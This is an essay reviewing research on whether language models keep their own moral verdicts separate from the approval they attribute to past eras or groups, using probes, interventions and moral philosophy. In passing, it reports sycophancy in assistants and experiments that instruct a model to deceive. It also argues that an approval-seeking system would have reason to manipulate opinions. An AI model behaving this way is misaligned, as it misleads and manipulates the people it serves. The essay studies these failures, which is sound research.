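# Whether language models keep "approved then" and "approved by them" apart from "wrong"

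## The question and the tools used to study it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. A model can produce more than one kind of moral statement about the same practice. For child labour in factories, for example, it can output "it is wrong", "most English mill owners in 1830 approved of it", and "group X approves of it today", where X is a present-day group.

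The first sentence condemns the practice without attributing that view to anyone. The other two report somebody's view, and a reader can accept both reports while condemning the practice. Such reports express attributed approval, which is what the model represents some group or period as approving of. Attributed approval is group-relative when it is tied to a nation, party or faith, and era-relative when it is tied to a date. The sentence about mill owners is both. The model's "own verdict" is what it treats as right or wrong when the question names no group or period.

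The sentence about mill owners is a reasonable guess about the past, but no one surveyed them. Children under 13 made up roughly 10 to 20% of the workers in British cotton, wool, flax and silk mills in 1833, according to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, and many owners claimed that their factories could not run smoothly or compete without child workers. In *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers*, an 1835 defence of the factory system, Ure approvingly described machinery as a way to cut costs by replacing men with women and children. But some owners had begun to call for better conditions, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, so "most" is an inference. The question here is whether a model keeps such an attribution separate from its own verdict, which it could do even if the attribution were wrong.

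The model may compute "wrong" in one internal state and "approved of in 1830" in another, just as it might store the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun separately from the fact that medieval astronomers denied it. Or it may have a single approval signal that it reads from different viewpoints, so that "it is wrong" means "people around here, now, disapprove". Either arrangement could produce all three sentences, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which it has.

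### Why the answer matters

Some proposals for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would want, depend on the answer. Nobody knows how to write a full definition of what is good, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing may already have a usable concept of it. These proposals would define an AI system's goals in terms of that concept.

John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple internal representation of human values. Wentworth's later post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* builds on this idea. It proposes finding the AI's internal concept of the target and the part of the AI that searches for plans, then rewiring the search to aim at the concept. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly update, keeps the same outline.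 Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, proposed a similar method for a different kind of AI, which is to locate the activity that goes with "human flourishing" and edit the system so that it places a very high value on whatever sets off that activity.

Byrnes also noticed this difficulty. Suppose engineers find the concept by recording which artificial neurons fire when a character in a video says "human flourishing". Those neurons might represent "person saying the words" instead of human flourishing. Byrnes conceded that this could go wrong and proposed further checks on what the activity responds to. The same doubt applies to "good". Engineers might search for it with examples such as murder and kindness, on which nearly everybody's approval matches the verdict, and find a representation of what people approve of instead. A system aimed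 at approval would have a reason to change people's opinions, since that would raise approval as surely as better conduct would. It might also keep the opinions of whichever decade supplied its text, which in 1830 could have included mill owners' opinion of child labour.

Even their own authors don't consider these proposals certain to work. Wentworth gave alignment by default about a 10% chance of working in the short term, and Byrnes himself used the word "mediocre". One reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts laden with human values may not come naturally to an AI, in which case there would be no suitable concept to point the AI at.

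### From text to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the passage more probable. After "The children started work at five in the", a trained model puts most of the probability on "morning".

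A language model's training text contains factory owners' pamphlets as well as reformers' speeches, and to predict both well, the model has to track who is writing. It can therefore continue a text in many voices. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax.

Further training then makes the model answer by default in the voice of a helpful assistant. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers. Asked whether a mill should hire seven-year-olds, a model might give one answer that explains the harm and another that suggests a wage; an annotator picks the first. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict such choices by giving each answer a single score, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. *Unsupervised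 Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that all such methods ultimately depend on human labels or on models that imitate human labellers.

So people's approval has helped shape when an assistant says "it is wrong." This does not settle whether the assistant can tell what is wrong from what people disapprove of. Children learn right and wrong largely from the approval of adults, and many grow up able to think that their parents approved of something wrong. But *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reviews research showing that assistants trained on people's comparisons of answers often match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, probably because the people comparing answers rewarded agreement.

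### Hidden states, probes, directions and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every word has a list of numbers called its hidden state, which is usually thousands of numbers long. For the final word of "Paris is in France", the list might begin 0.8, −1.3, 0.2. The model computes its next word from the hidden state of the last word. The numbers aren't labeled, so researchers need a way to find out what they encode.

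The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one property off hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

With weights of 2, 0 and −1 for the three numbers above, and a constant *b* of zero, the score is 1.6 − 0 − 0.2 = 1.4. In a probe for truth, a positive score counts as "true". Researchers fit the weights to examples with known answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then used it to score statements that people of a past era would have accepted.

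The weights also define a direction, a line in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. A cruder way to find a direction is to average the hidden states of many true statements and subtract the average for many false ones. Directions can also track properties other than truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* describes one, found by Lu and colleagues, that tracks how strongly a model is acting as its default assistant rather than as some other character. To compare two directions, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the reading on the other.

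Probes only read hidden states. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state or a component's output and check whether the answer changes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". Researchers can copy a component's activity from one prompt into a slightly different one, for example from a prompt about comforting a crying child into one about mocking the child. If the answer then moves towards approval, that component carries part of the judgment. Researchers can also add a direction to the hidden state or remove one. For a direction *d* of length 1, removal means replacing the hidden state *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, which sets the reading along *d* to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *d*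 unchanged. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the same direction often works for both measuring a property and steering the output.

### Readable is not the same as used

An accurate probe shows that the hidden states record some difference between its training examples, but this may not be the difference the researcher had in mind. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe can predict from the prompt alone whether a model will write working code, but the prompt's length also predicts this better than chance. To correct for this, the study subtracted the part of each number in the hidden state that prompt length could account for, then tested what remained.

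Truth probes have the same weakness. Von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it. In one, which closely resembles the question about approval, the model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, so a probe that tracks the character's belief will mark the wrong answer as true. In another, the right answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. A third makes the false answer the more likely continuation. The team tested eight probes from earlier work, and every one failed at least once. A "wrongness" probe trained on murder and theft could fail in the same way, by tracking what people condemn. To detect this, researchers need discordant items, which are practices where the model's own verdict differs from the approval it attributes to others. Child factory labour is one if the model condemns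 it and represents the mill owners as approving.

Even a probe that reads the right property doesn't show whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in the last layer of image models that count objects, probes could accurately read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, even though those activations no longer influenced the output. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the activations for the same parts, but changing them could still change the answer.

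In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a truth probe detects and what affects a model's answers. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model, and instructed it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set, they ranked features by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how strongly each affected the model's answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, so the intervention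 pushed the model towards the word "False" and did not make it more honest.

Moral content shows a similar gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses. Liga and colleagues could read from hidden states whether a phrase concerned morality or some other standard, such as manners or prudence. When they removed or exchanged the direction that carried this information in eight models, the preference for the morally better phrase fell by 2 to 11% in seven of them, so the verdict depended only slightly on this information. A model could likewise store the mill owners' approval of child labour in readable form without using it in its own verdict.

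### What "own verdict" means

The phrase needs a definition that an experimenter can apply, and research on lying provides a model for one. Von Klinski and colleagues had to define what a language model "believes", given that it can play a flat-earther as easily as an astronomer. They used the model's default belief, which is the position that the default assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they gave the model the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", asked each question five times with some randomness in the wording of the replies, and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

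An experimenter can find an assistant's own verdict the same way, by asking it several times, in neutral words, whether employing young children in factories is wrong, without naming a country, a party or a date. If the answers agree, that is its own verdict on the practice. For a model without assistant training, the nearest equivalent is its most probable continuation of a sentence that names nobody. Von Klinski and colleagues threw out every question on which the assistant's answer disagreed with the known facts, but moral questions have no such answer key, so an experimenter can check little more than consistency.

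This definition applies whether or not a model has convictions, feels disapproval, or would stand by its answer under pressure. Sturgeon and colleagues treat factual belief similarly, using the word as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure, without claiming that the model literally believes anything. The definition also doesn't require the verdict to be correct or independent of approval. When a question names no group, the model may still give the answer of a particular group, perhaps the annotators who compared the assistant's replies or the writers who dominate its training text. Ruling out that possibility by definition would assume an answer to the question being studied.

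A direct test would use discordant items, where the model's own verdict differs from the approval it attributes to a period or group. It would locate both in the model's hidden states, change one and check whether the other changes. Few studies come close to this, and most of the evidence is indirect. Sturgeon and colleagues study eras and internal states, but their statements are about facts. Liga and colleagues intervene on moral verdicts without examining whose approval is involved. Studies that compare models with opinion surveys name the groups but examine only the models' answers. Other studies train models only on old text. This can show what verdicts a period's writing produces, but researchers would have to examine the model's internal states to tell whether it keeps those verdicts separate from the period's approval.

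## Conceptual analysis: what separation would look like

Moral philosophers have long distinguished moral verdicts from reports of what people approve of. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare held that a person who sincerely says "you ought to visit them" is telling the hearer to go. But people also say this when they mean only that a visit would meet a standard some group accepts. Hare called this the "inverted commas" use, as if the speaker had put quotation marks around the moral word. A speaker who uses "ought" this way isn't telling anyone to do anything, and so can sensibly add "but I wouldn't bother".

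A speaker may report a standard without naming the people who hold it. In *Logic Fact and representation*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) quotes Hare, who describes these people as people in general or "a certain kind of people not specified but well understood". An assistant that says "child labour is wrong" might likewise be reporting the standard of a group it doesn't name.

Hare thought that speakers drift into this inverted-commas use as their standards harden, until a judgment that once guided conduct only describes a convention. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that the drift can happen in stages, because a speaker is either telling someone to act or stating a fact, though the wish behind the words may weaken by degrees. Hare also described lip service, in which a speaker praises something only because everyone else does. Training on annotators' preferences could produce something similar in an assistant.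 An experimenter could check for this by editing the hidden state behind "wrong" and seeing what else changes. If the edit changed the label that a model gives to child labour but not its advice to a factory manager about hiring, the label would resemble Hare's inverted-commas use.

### What "wrong" might add to "approved by S"

Suppose a reader knows that some group S approves of child labour in factories, and is then told that the practice is wrong. Moral realists, who think that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, would say that this adds a further fact about the practice, one that a complete survey of everybody's opinions would leave out.

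The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines relativism as the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture or a historical period. On this view, "S approves" states one standpoint, and "it is wrong" relies on a second that the speaker has left out.

Expressivists think that calling a practice "wrong" voices the speaker's disapproval, roughly as "boo!" does, and adds no information about the practice. Voicing disapproval differs from reporting it, since "I disapprove of child labour" is a statement about the speaker and would be false if the speaker were lying. Hare's view is similar, but he takes "wrong" to express a command instead of disapproval.

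The philosopher John Searle objected that moral words keep their meaning in sentences that don't condemn or praise anything, such as "If child labour is wrong, Parliament should ban it". Likewise, "this used to be good" doesn't mean "I used to commend this". Hare replied that people learn "good" from plain statements and combine it with what they know about "if" and about questions, but Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks neither philosopher explained well enough how people do this. A probe trained on plain condemnations may detect the act of condemning rather than the meaning of "wrong", so experimenters should also test it on conditionals like Searle's and on questions about the same practices.

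None of these theories implies how a particular model works inside. A realist could believe that language models have learned only what people approve of, and a relativist could find a model that represents its default standard in a separate hidden state. Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), distinguishes the claim that moral judgments implicitly refer to a group or standard from claims about which demands apply to people and what makes a judgment true. The question about language models is closest to the claim about implicit reference, but it concerns hidden states instead of meanings.

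### Wrong relative to an agreement

Harman had defended the idea of implicit reference in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), which Mexico's national university reissued in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). A dog can be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large, full stop. Harman argues that "it was wrong of her to do that" also needs something to be relative to, namely an agreement among people who each intend to keep to certain principles provided that the others do. The "ought" in such judgments has four places to fill:

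Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

Here *A* is the person, *D* the kind of act, *C* the considerations in play and *M* the motivating attitudes, which Harman traces to the agreement. Speakers seldom mention *C* or *M*. By default, *C* is everything relevant and *M* is the attitudes the speaker and listeners share. But a speaker can fill *M* with other people's attitudes, as when somebody says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek and then says they plan to hit back. Harman identifies this with Hare's inverted-commas use. The verdict and the report have the same form and differ only in whose attitudes fill *M*.

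Even so, Harman distinguishes wrongness from disapproval. He imagines a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, but other principles they have agreed to imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. Relative to that society's own agreement, the owners ought to free their slaves, even though everyone approves of slavery. So a model could represent three things about a society: what its members approve of, what their principles imply, and the model's own verdict.

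The wording of a test question can also affect the answer. Harman's thesis covers only what he calls inner judgments, which presuppose that the speaker's moral reasons could move the person judged. Harman finds "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" oddly weak, because it seems such reasons could not have moved Hitler, but he finds "what Hitler did was wrong" fine. A model might therefore give different answers to "Was it wrong of the mill owner to hire a six-year-old?" and "Is hiring six-year-olds wrong?" without changing its verdict on the practice.

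### Judging people of the past

In *Interlude*, a short chapter on relativism, Williams (1972) attacks the cruder view that "right" means "right for a given society" and that it is therefore wrong to condemn other societies. The conclusion uses "wrong" without tying it to any society, so the view contradicts itself. Williams also traces how people slip into it. They start with the claim that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti of West Africa, move to "right among the Ashanti", and end with the claim that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right. Somewhere in these small changes of wording, a report of what the Ashanti approved of becomes a judgment that the practice was right. A model trained on prose full of such slips could have trouble keeping reports of approval apart from moral judgments.

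Williams later defended a narrower position, the relativism of distance. Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, explains that it depends on whether a group today could adopt the other way of life without losing its grip on reality. Nobody now can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call those outlooks right or wrong. *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* says he made one exception, for past conceptions of social justice. This exception would presumably cover slavery and child labour.

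Fricker objects that Williams's condition excludes far too much. A group of people today couldn't sincerely adopt Victorian attitudes to women's votes or bare ankles, yet Williams didn't want to put the Victorians beyond judgment. In *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, Gray (2024) defends Williams by reading his term "outlook" differently. Fricker proposes relativising only blame. People whose society gave them no way to see that a practice was wrong don't deserve blame for it, but later generations can still judge that they fell short.

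A model's answers could follow either pattern. It might decline to judge the samurai, which isn't the same as approving, so a test needs to allow "no verdict" as an answer. Or it might blame a mill owner of 1830 less than one today while calling the practice wrong in both cases. An experimenter who asked only "Did the owner do anything wrong?" could mistake that difference in blame for a difference in the model's verdict on the practice.

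### If everyone approved, would it still be wrong?

Psychologists have a test for whether people separate wrongness from approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how, starting in the 1970s, Elliot Turiel and colleagues told young children about one child hitting another and about a child wearing pyjamas to school, and the children reacted very differently to the two. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) lists the questions used in such studies: whether the act is wrong, how seriously wrong it is, whether it would be right if the teacher said the school had no rule against it, and whether the rule holds everywhere. If a child says that hitting would be wrong even without a rule, the judgment is authority-independent.

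Kelly and colleagues challenged the idea that moral judgments reliably show this pattern. They asked about wrongdoing by adults, using cases of whipping in which they varied the date or what the authorities allowed, and the answers did not support the distinction. Critics replied that some of these cases mix a moral question with a question about who is in charge.

A researcher can ask a chatbot whether sending six-year-olds into factories would still be wrong if everyone in a country approved of it. A "yes" rules out the simplest confusion, in which the model's verdict just matches the approval of whichever group the prompt mentions. It rules out little else, because present-day writers condemn child labour even where everybody accepts it, and a model that only repeated their disapproval would also pass. Changing the question to "if everyone, including people like us, approved" helps less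 than it seems to, since the model's training data also includes those writers' views on that question.

### Who approved in 1850?

"Approved in 1850" is incomplete unless it specifies who approved. In the United States that year, slaveholders defended slavery, abolitionists campaigned against it, and enslaved people risked their lives to escape it. Someone who condemns slavery today agrees with the abolitionists and the enslaved people.

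Fricker's *Styles of Moral Relativism* discusses a case in which one group's view is easy to overlook. Medieval samurai supposedly tested new swords by cutting down a random passer-by, and writers on relativism have used this to show how far moral codes can differ. Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams point out that the example assumes the whole society approved, including the passers-by. A practice can persist because powerful people get away with it, and Neil Levy adds that inferring permission from the practice lets the samurai decide what counted as moral for everyone.

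A model's estimate of an era's approval may contain the same mistake, because some groups left far more text than others. If approval(*g*) is group *g*'s attitude, from −1 for condemnation to +1 for approval, and *w*(*g*) is the group's weight, then the era's approval is the sum of *w*(*g*) × approval(*g*) over all groups. Suppose that slaveholders and their allies wrote 70% of the surviving text on slavery in some region, abolitionists 25% and enslaved people 5%. Weighted by text, approval is 0.70 − 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.40. If the same groups were 30%, 20% and 50% of the population, weighting by population would give 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.40. The percentages are invented, but they show that the sign of "approved in 1850" can depend on how the groups are weighted, even if their attitudes stay the same.

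Test questions should name a group as well as a date. An experimenter can then change only the group, by comparing slaveholders with abolitionists in 1850, or only the date, by comparing mill owners in 1830 with factory owners in 1930. If a reading changes with the group while the date stays fixed, the model is tracking more than how old-fashioned the text sounds.

### Three hypotheses about a model

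Hare's remark about an unnamed group suggests a third arrangement besides the two in the previous section.

On the *separate states* hypothesis, the model represents its own judgment of whether a practice is wrong separately from the approval it attributes to particular people or periods. The two can influence each other, since widespread horror at a practice is some evidence that it is wrong, but either can change without the other.

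On the *one signal* hypothesis, the model has only an approval signal, and the prompt sets whose viewpoint it reflects. The signal is positive after "Mill owners in 1830 thought that child labour was" and negative after "Child labour is", which leaves the viewpoint in the here and now.

On the *default group* hypothesis, the model's own verdict is the approval or disapproval of one group that the prompt doesn't name, such as the annotators. The model may also track many other groups.

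Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, offer a theory of human conduct that would suit either of the last two arrangements. They define a norm as behaviour encouraged by a widely shared, conventional pattern of social approval or disapproval, and they model human decisions as pattern completion, much as a language model completes text. But they write that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. Here "bad" has to mean more than "against the community's norms", unless it means "against some other community's norms".

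The hypotheses make different predictions about prompts such as "Mill owners in 1830 thought that child labour was acceptable", provided that the model itself condemns the practice.

| | Separate states | One signal | Default group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What probes can read while the model processes the owners' view | The owners' approval and the model's own verdict | The owners' approval only | The owners' approval and the default group's disapproval |
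| What a verdict probe tracks across many practices | The verdict, even where it differs from every group's approval | The approval of whichever viewpoint is active | The default group's approval |
| Effect of editing approval | Changes reports of approval and leaves verdicts alone | Changes the answer to whichever question the prompt asks | Changes verdicts only if the edit affects the default group |

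### One hundred practices

Most moral examples can't distinguish these hypotheses. Suppose 100 practices each have two labels, one for whether the model represents a named past group as approving and one for the model's own verdict. The labels agree on 80 practices, such as murder and caring for the sick, and differ on the other 20, which are the discordant items. A probe that reads only the past group's approval will match the verdict on 80% of all the practices, as a decent but noisy verdict probe might, but on none of the discordant items.

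Real probes make mistakes, so the contrast is less stark. If a probe reads approval correctly 90% of the time, it matches the verdict on 72 of the 80 practices where approval and verdict agree and, through its errors, on 2 of the 20 where they differ, or 74% overall. A probe that reads the verdict poorly could also score 74%.

| What the probe reads | Score on all 100 verdict labels | Score on the 20 discordant items |
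|---|---|---|
| Approval, without errors | 80% | 0% |
| Approval, correct 90% of the time | 74% | 10% |
| Verdict, correct 74% of the time | 74% | 74% |
| Nothing (coin tosses) | 50% | 50% |

A score well below 50% on the discordant items shows that the probe is consistently tracking something other than its target. But twenty items is a small sample, and random guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time.

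The items also need to include disagreements between past and present judgments in both directions. Powerful groups once approved of child factory labour and slaveholding, which people now condemn. Bare ankles were once condemned and are now accepted. If all 20 discordant items were old cruelties, a probe that labelled anything old and harsh-sounding "wrong" would score 100%. Sturgeon and colleagues used the factual counterpart of a discordant item, a false statement that people of an era believed.

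Overlap between the labels also distorts the comparison of directions. Suppose a model stores its verdict *v* and the group's approval *u*, each +1 or −1, along perpendicular unit vectors **a** and **b**, so that its hidden state is *v***a** + *u***b**. Suppose also that each label marks half of the 100 practices as acceptable and that the 20 disagreements split evenly. An experimenter who subtracts the average hidden state for wrong practices from the average for acceptable ones gets 2(**a** + 0.6**b**). Doing the same with the approval labels gives 2(0.6**a** + **b**). The cosine between the two is 1.2 ÷ 1.36, or about 0.88. The experimenter would conclude that verdict and approval are nearly the same direction, even though the model keeps them completely separate. If the labels disagreed on half of the practices, the method would recover the directions of **a** and **b**, and the cosine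 would be 0.

### The double dissociation

The best evidence for separate states would be a double dissociation, an idea from the study of brain injuries. If one patient loses the ability to speak but understands speech, and another speaks fluently but understands little, then speaking and understanding probably depend on partly different mechanisms. A single patient wouldn't be enough, because one ability might be more easily damaged than the other.

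The experimenter would ask the model two questions about each discordant item: did the mill owners approve, and is it wrong? Suppose the model's answers to both initially match its usual answers 95% of the time. Removing the approval direction should lower the first figure, perhaps to 55%, and leave the second near 95%. Removing the verdict direction should do the reverse. Removing random directions of the same size should have little effect on either figure.

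Separation can be tested only with discordant items, those where people's approval or disapproval of an act doesn't match whether it is wrong. When the two match, a model that no longer judges murder to be wrong can still answer "wrong" because it knows that everyone condemns murder, and the test won't detect the loss.

If the dissociation doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret. The two states could be separate in the middle layers and then feed into shared components that turn any evaluation into words, so an edit near the output would disturb both answers. This is a realistic worry, since Liga and colleagues found that moral verdicts run through the same components as judgments of manners and prudence. Their study also sets a useful precedent, because they wrote down what each possible result would mean before running any model on their new test phrases. They warn that components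 look more specialised than they are if researchers test them on the examples used to find them.

A double dissociation would count against the one-signal hypothesis but could still be consistent with the default-group hypothesis. If a model stores the annotators' disapproval of child labour separately from the mill owners' approval, removing one might well leave the other intact. To support separate states, the verdict would also have to be separable from the default group's approval, and nobody knows in advance which group that is. Suppose a model condemns factory farming and represents most people today as accepting it. Then its default group isn't the present-day majority, but it could still be moral philosophers or the company's annotators.

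With enough groups to compare, one will match the model's verdicts by luck. If 1,000 groups answered ten yes-or-no questions at random, about one would match all ten of the model's verdicts. An experimenter therefore has to name the candidate groups beforehand and test them on practices that played no part in choosing them. The group also has to be a real one, because "people who agree with the model" would match every time and explain nothing. Finding such a group would not show that its opinions deserve more weight than those held in 1830. That depends partly on whether the historical trend has any moral authority.

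The one-signal and default-group hypotheses are even harder to tell apart. Both treat the verdict as somebody's approval, and both can use the same direction for verdicts and reports. They make different predictions only when the prompt names nobody. Suppose a prompt asks about child labour in the prose of an 1830 pamphlet, without giving a date or group. The verdict should move towards the mill owners' view if the context sets the viewpoint, but stay the same if the model has a fixed default group. The default group could also vary, as in Harman's account, where the unstated attitudes are those that the speaker and listeners share. A model that worked this way would also change its verdict with the context, and its default group would be the same thing as the current viewpoint.

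Probing the model's hidden states might be more informative here than reading its answers. While the model processes a sentence about the mill owners' opinion, the experimenter can check whether the hidden states also carry the disapproval the model would express if asked for its own view. A model with a single signal set to the mill owners' viewpoint could not represent that disapproval at the same time, but a model with a standing default group could represent both. The experimenter would have to take the reading at the words about the mill owners, before any question about right and wrong, because a model with one signal could switch viewpoint when the question arrived.

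## Probing studies of other people's factual beliefs

In the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists devised for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has kept Sally's belief apart from the marble's real position. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for this ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend.

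Sally's false belief is the factual counterpart of a discordant item. Researchers know a fair amount about how language models process false-belief stories, so these stories can serve as an example of what separation inside a model looks like and how much evidence is needed to show it.

### Probes for a character and an observer

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories from BigToM, a set of short theory-of-mind tests. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. After each version, the researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They labeled the statement by whether Noor would believe it and by whether an all-knowing "oracle" would.

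They ran these texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained linear probes on each of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads accurately predicted the oracle's label. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's label no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

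That 80% accuracy suggests that the probe picks up more than the oracle's view. Noor's label matches the oracle's when she sees the swap and is the opposite when she misses it. With equal numbers of each version, a head that carried only the oracle's view would match Noor's label on half of the examples. To reach 80%, a probe has to be right at least 60% of the time on the versions where Noor is mistaken. A probe can also read both labels at once from some single heads.

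To test whether the model used this information, the researchers added directions from the probes to the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what the character believed.

| Direction added to Mistral-7B | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
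| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the oracle" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Strengthening the character's view alone had no effect, perhaps because the oracle's signal was stronger. The direction that contrasted the two views doubled accuracy on false beliefs. It also helped somewhat on other kinds of questions. For example, accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on the false-belief versions of questions about what the character would do next.

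The same kind of edit worked less well on DeepSeek-7B, a second small model. It raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories with both versions correct rose only from 37% to 38%. The edit may just have made the model more likely to answer that the character was wrong. A similar edit for approval could mislead researchers by making a model answer "they approved" about every practice, so the test practices should include some that the mill owners condemned.

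The labels also don't fully support the word "self" in the study's title. The oracle's label comes from the story, in which the pitcher holds almond milk. A head that tracks this label may represent only what the pitcher holds in the story, not what the model itself treats as true about the world.

### Controls, scale and wording

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers use control tasks, such as testing whether a probe can also learn shuffled labels. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran such controls on probes for characters' beliefs and concluded that the representations have real structure and don't just reflect chance correlations. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), tested two families of models with 70 million to 70 billion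 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Probes detected other people's beliefs more accurately in larger models, and more accurately still after assistant training. Failing to find separate approval states in a small model would therefore be weak evidence that large models lack them.

The representations also depended on the wording of the prompt. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, representations of the oracle's view stayed fairly stable under rewording, while those of the character's belief shifted even with changes that shouldn't matter. Targeted edits to the hidden states could correct some of the model's wrong answers. If representations of approval are similarly sensitive to wording, a probe for the mill owners' attitude could fail on a new phrasing even though the model still represents the attitude, so testing with one prompt template won't be enough.

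A model's prediction can depend on the verb used to ask about a belief. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another may or may not see it happen. Some passages end with "Dave thinks the book is in the" and others with "Dave looks for the book in the". With "thinks", models leaned towards the old location even when Dave had watched the move. This is understandable, since people often say "he thinks" when they suspect he is mistaken. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) ran the same passages on 41 open models, and the larger ones responded more to what the character had seen.

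In "Mill owners thought that child labour was acceptable", the word "thought" could suggest that the writer doubts the claim. A probe might detect that doubt and appear to have found the model's own disapproval. An experimenter could check for this by comparing "thought it acceptable" with "praised it" or "allowed it".

### How a model fetches a belief

Probing shows that a belief is readable at some point in the model, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

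1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states at the names and objects carry marks for order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second; the bottle is the first object and the cup the second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the hidden state at "coffee" holds copies of Carla's mark and the cup's mark next to a mark of its own, "second drink". This binds character, object and state together.
3. When the question arrives, the model copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the final word of the prompt.
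4. An attention head at the final word looks back for the place where the same two marks sit together, and brings back "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and fetch it. This is the answer lookback.

The best evidence for this account comes from an intervention on the model's hidden states. The researchers wrote a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the hidden state at the final word from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the hidden state held the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. That answer makes sense only if the hidden state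 at that stage held "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses a visibility lookback. It gives the sentence about who sees whom its own mark in layers 10 to 23, then uses this mark at later words to fetch information about Carla. The model can then answer "coffee" instead of "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup. The team is less sure exactly what this lookback fetches.

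Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment on 80 stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds but not how often. The stories also contain no false beliefs for the model to keep apart from the truth, because each character is either right about a drink or doesn't know about it.

### Where belief and reality separate
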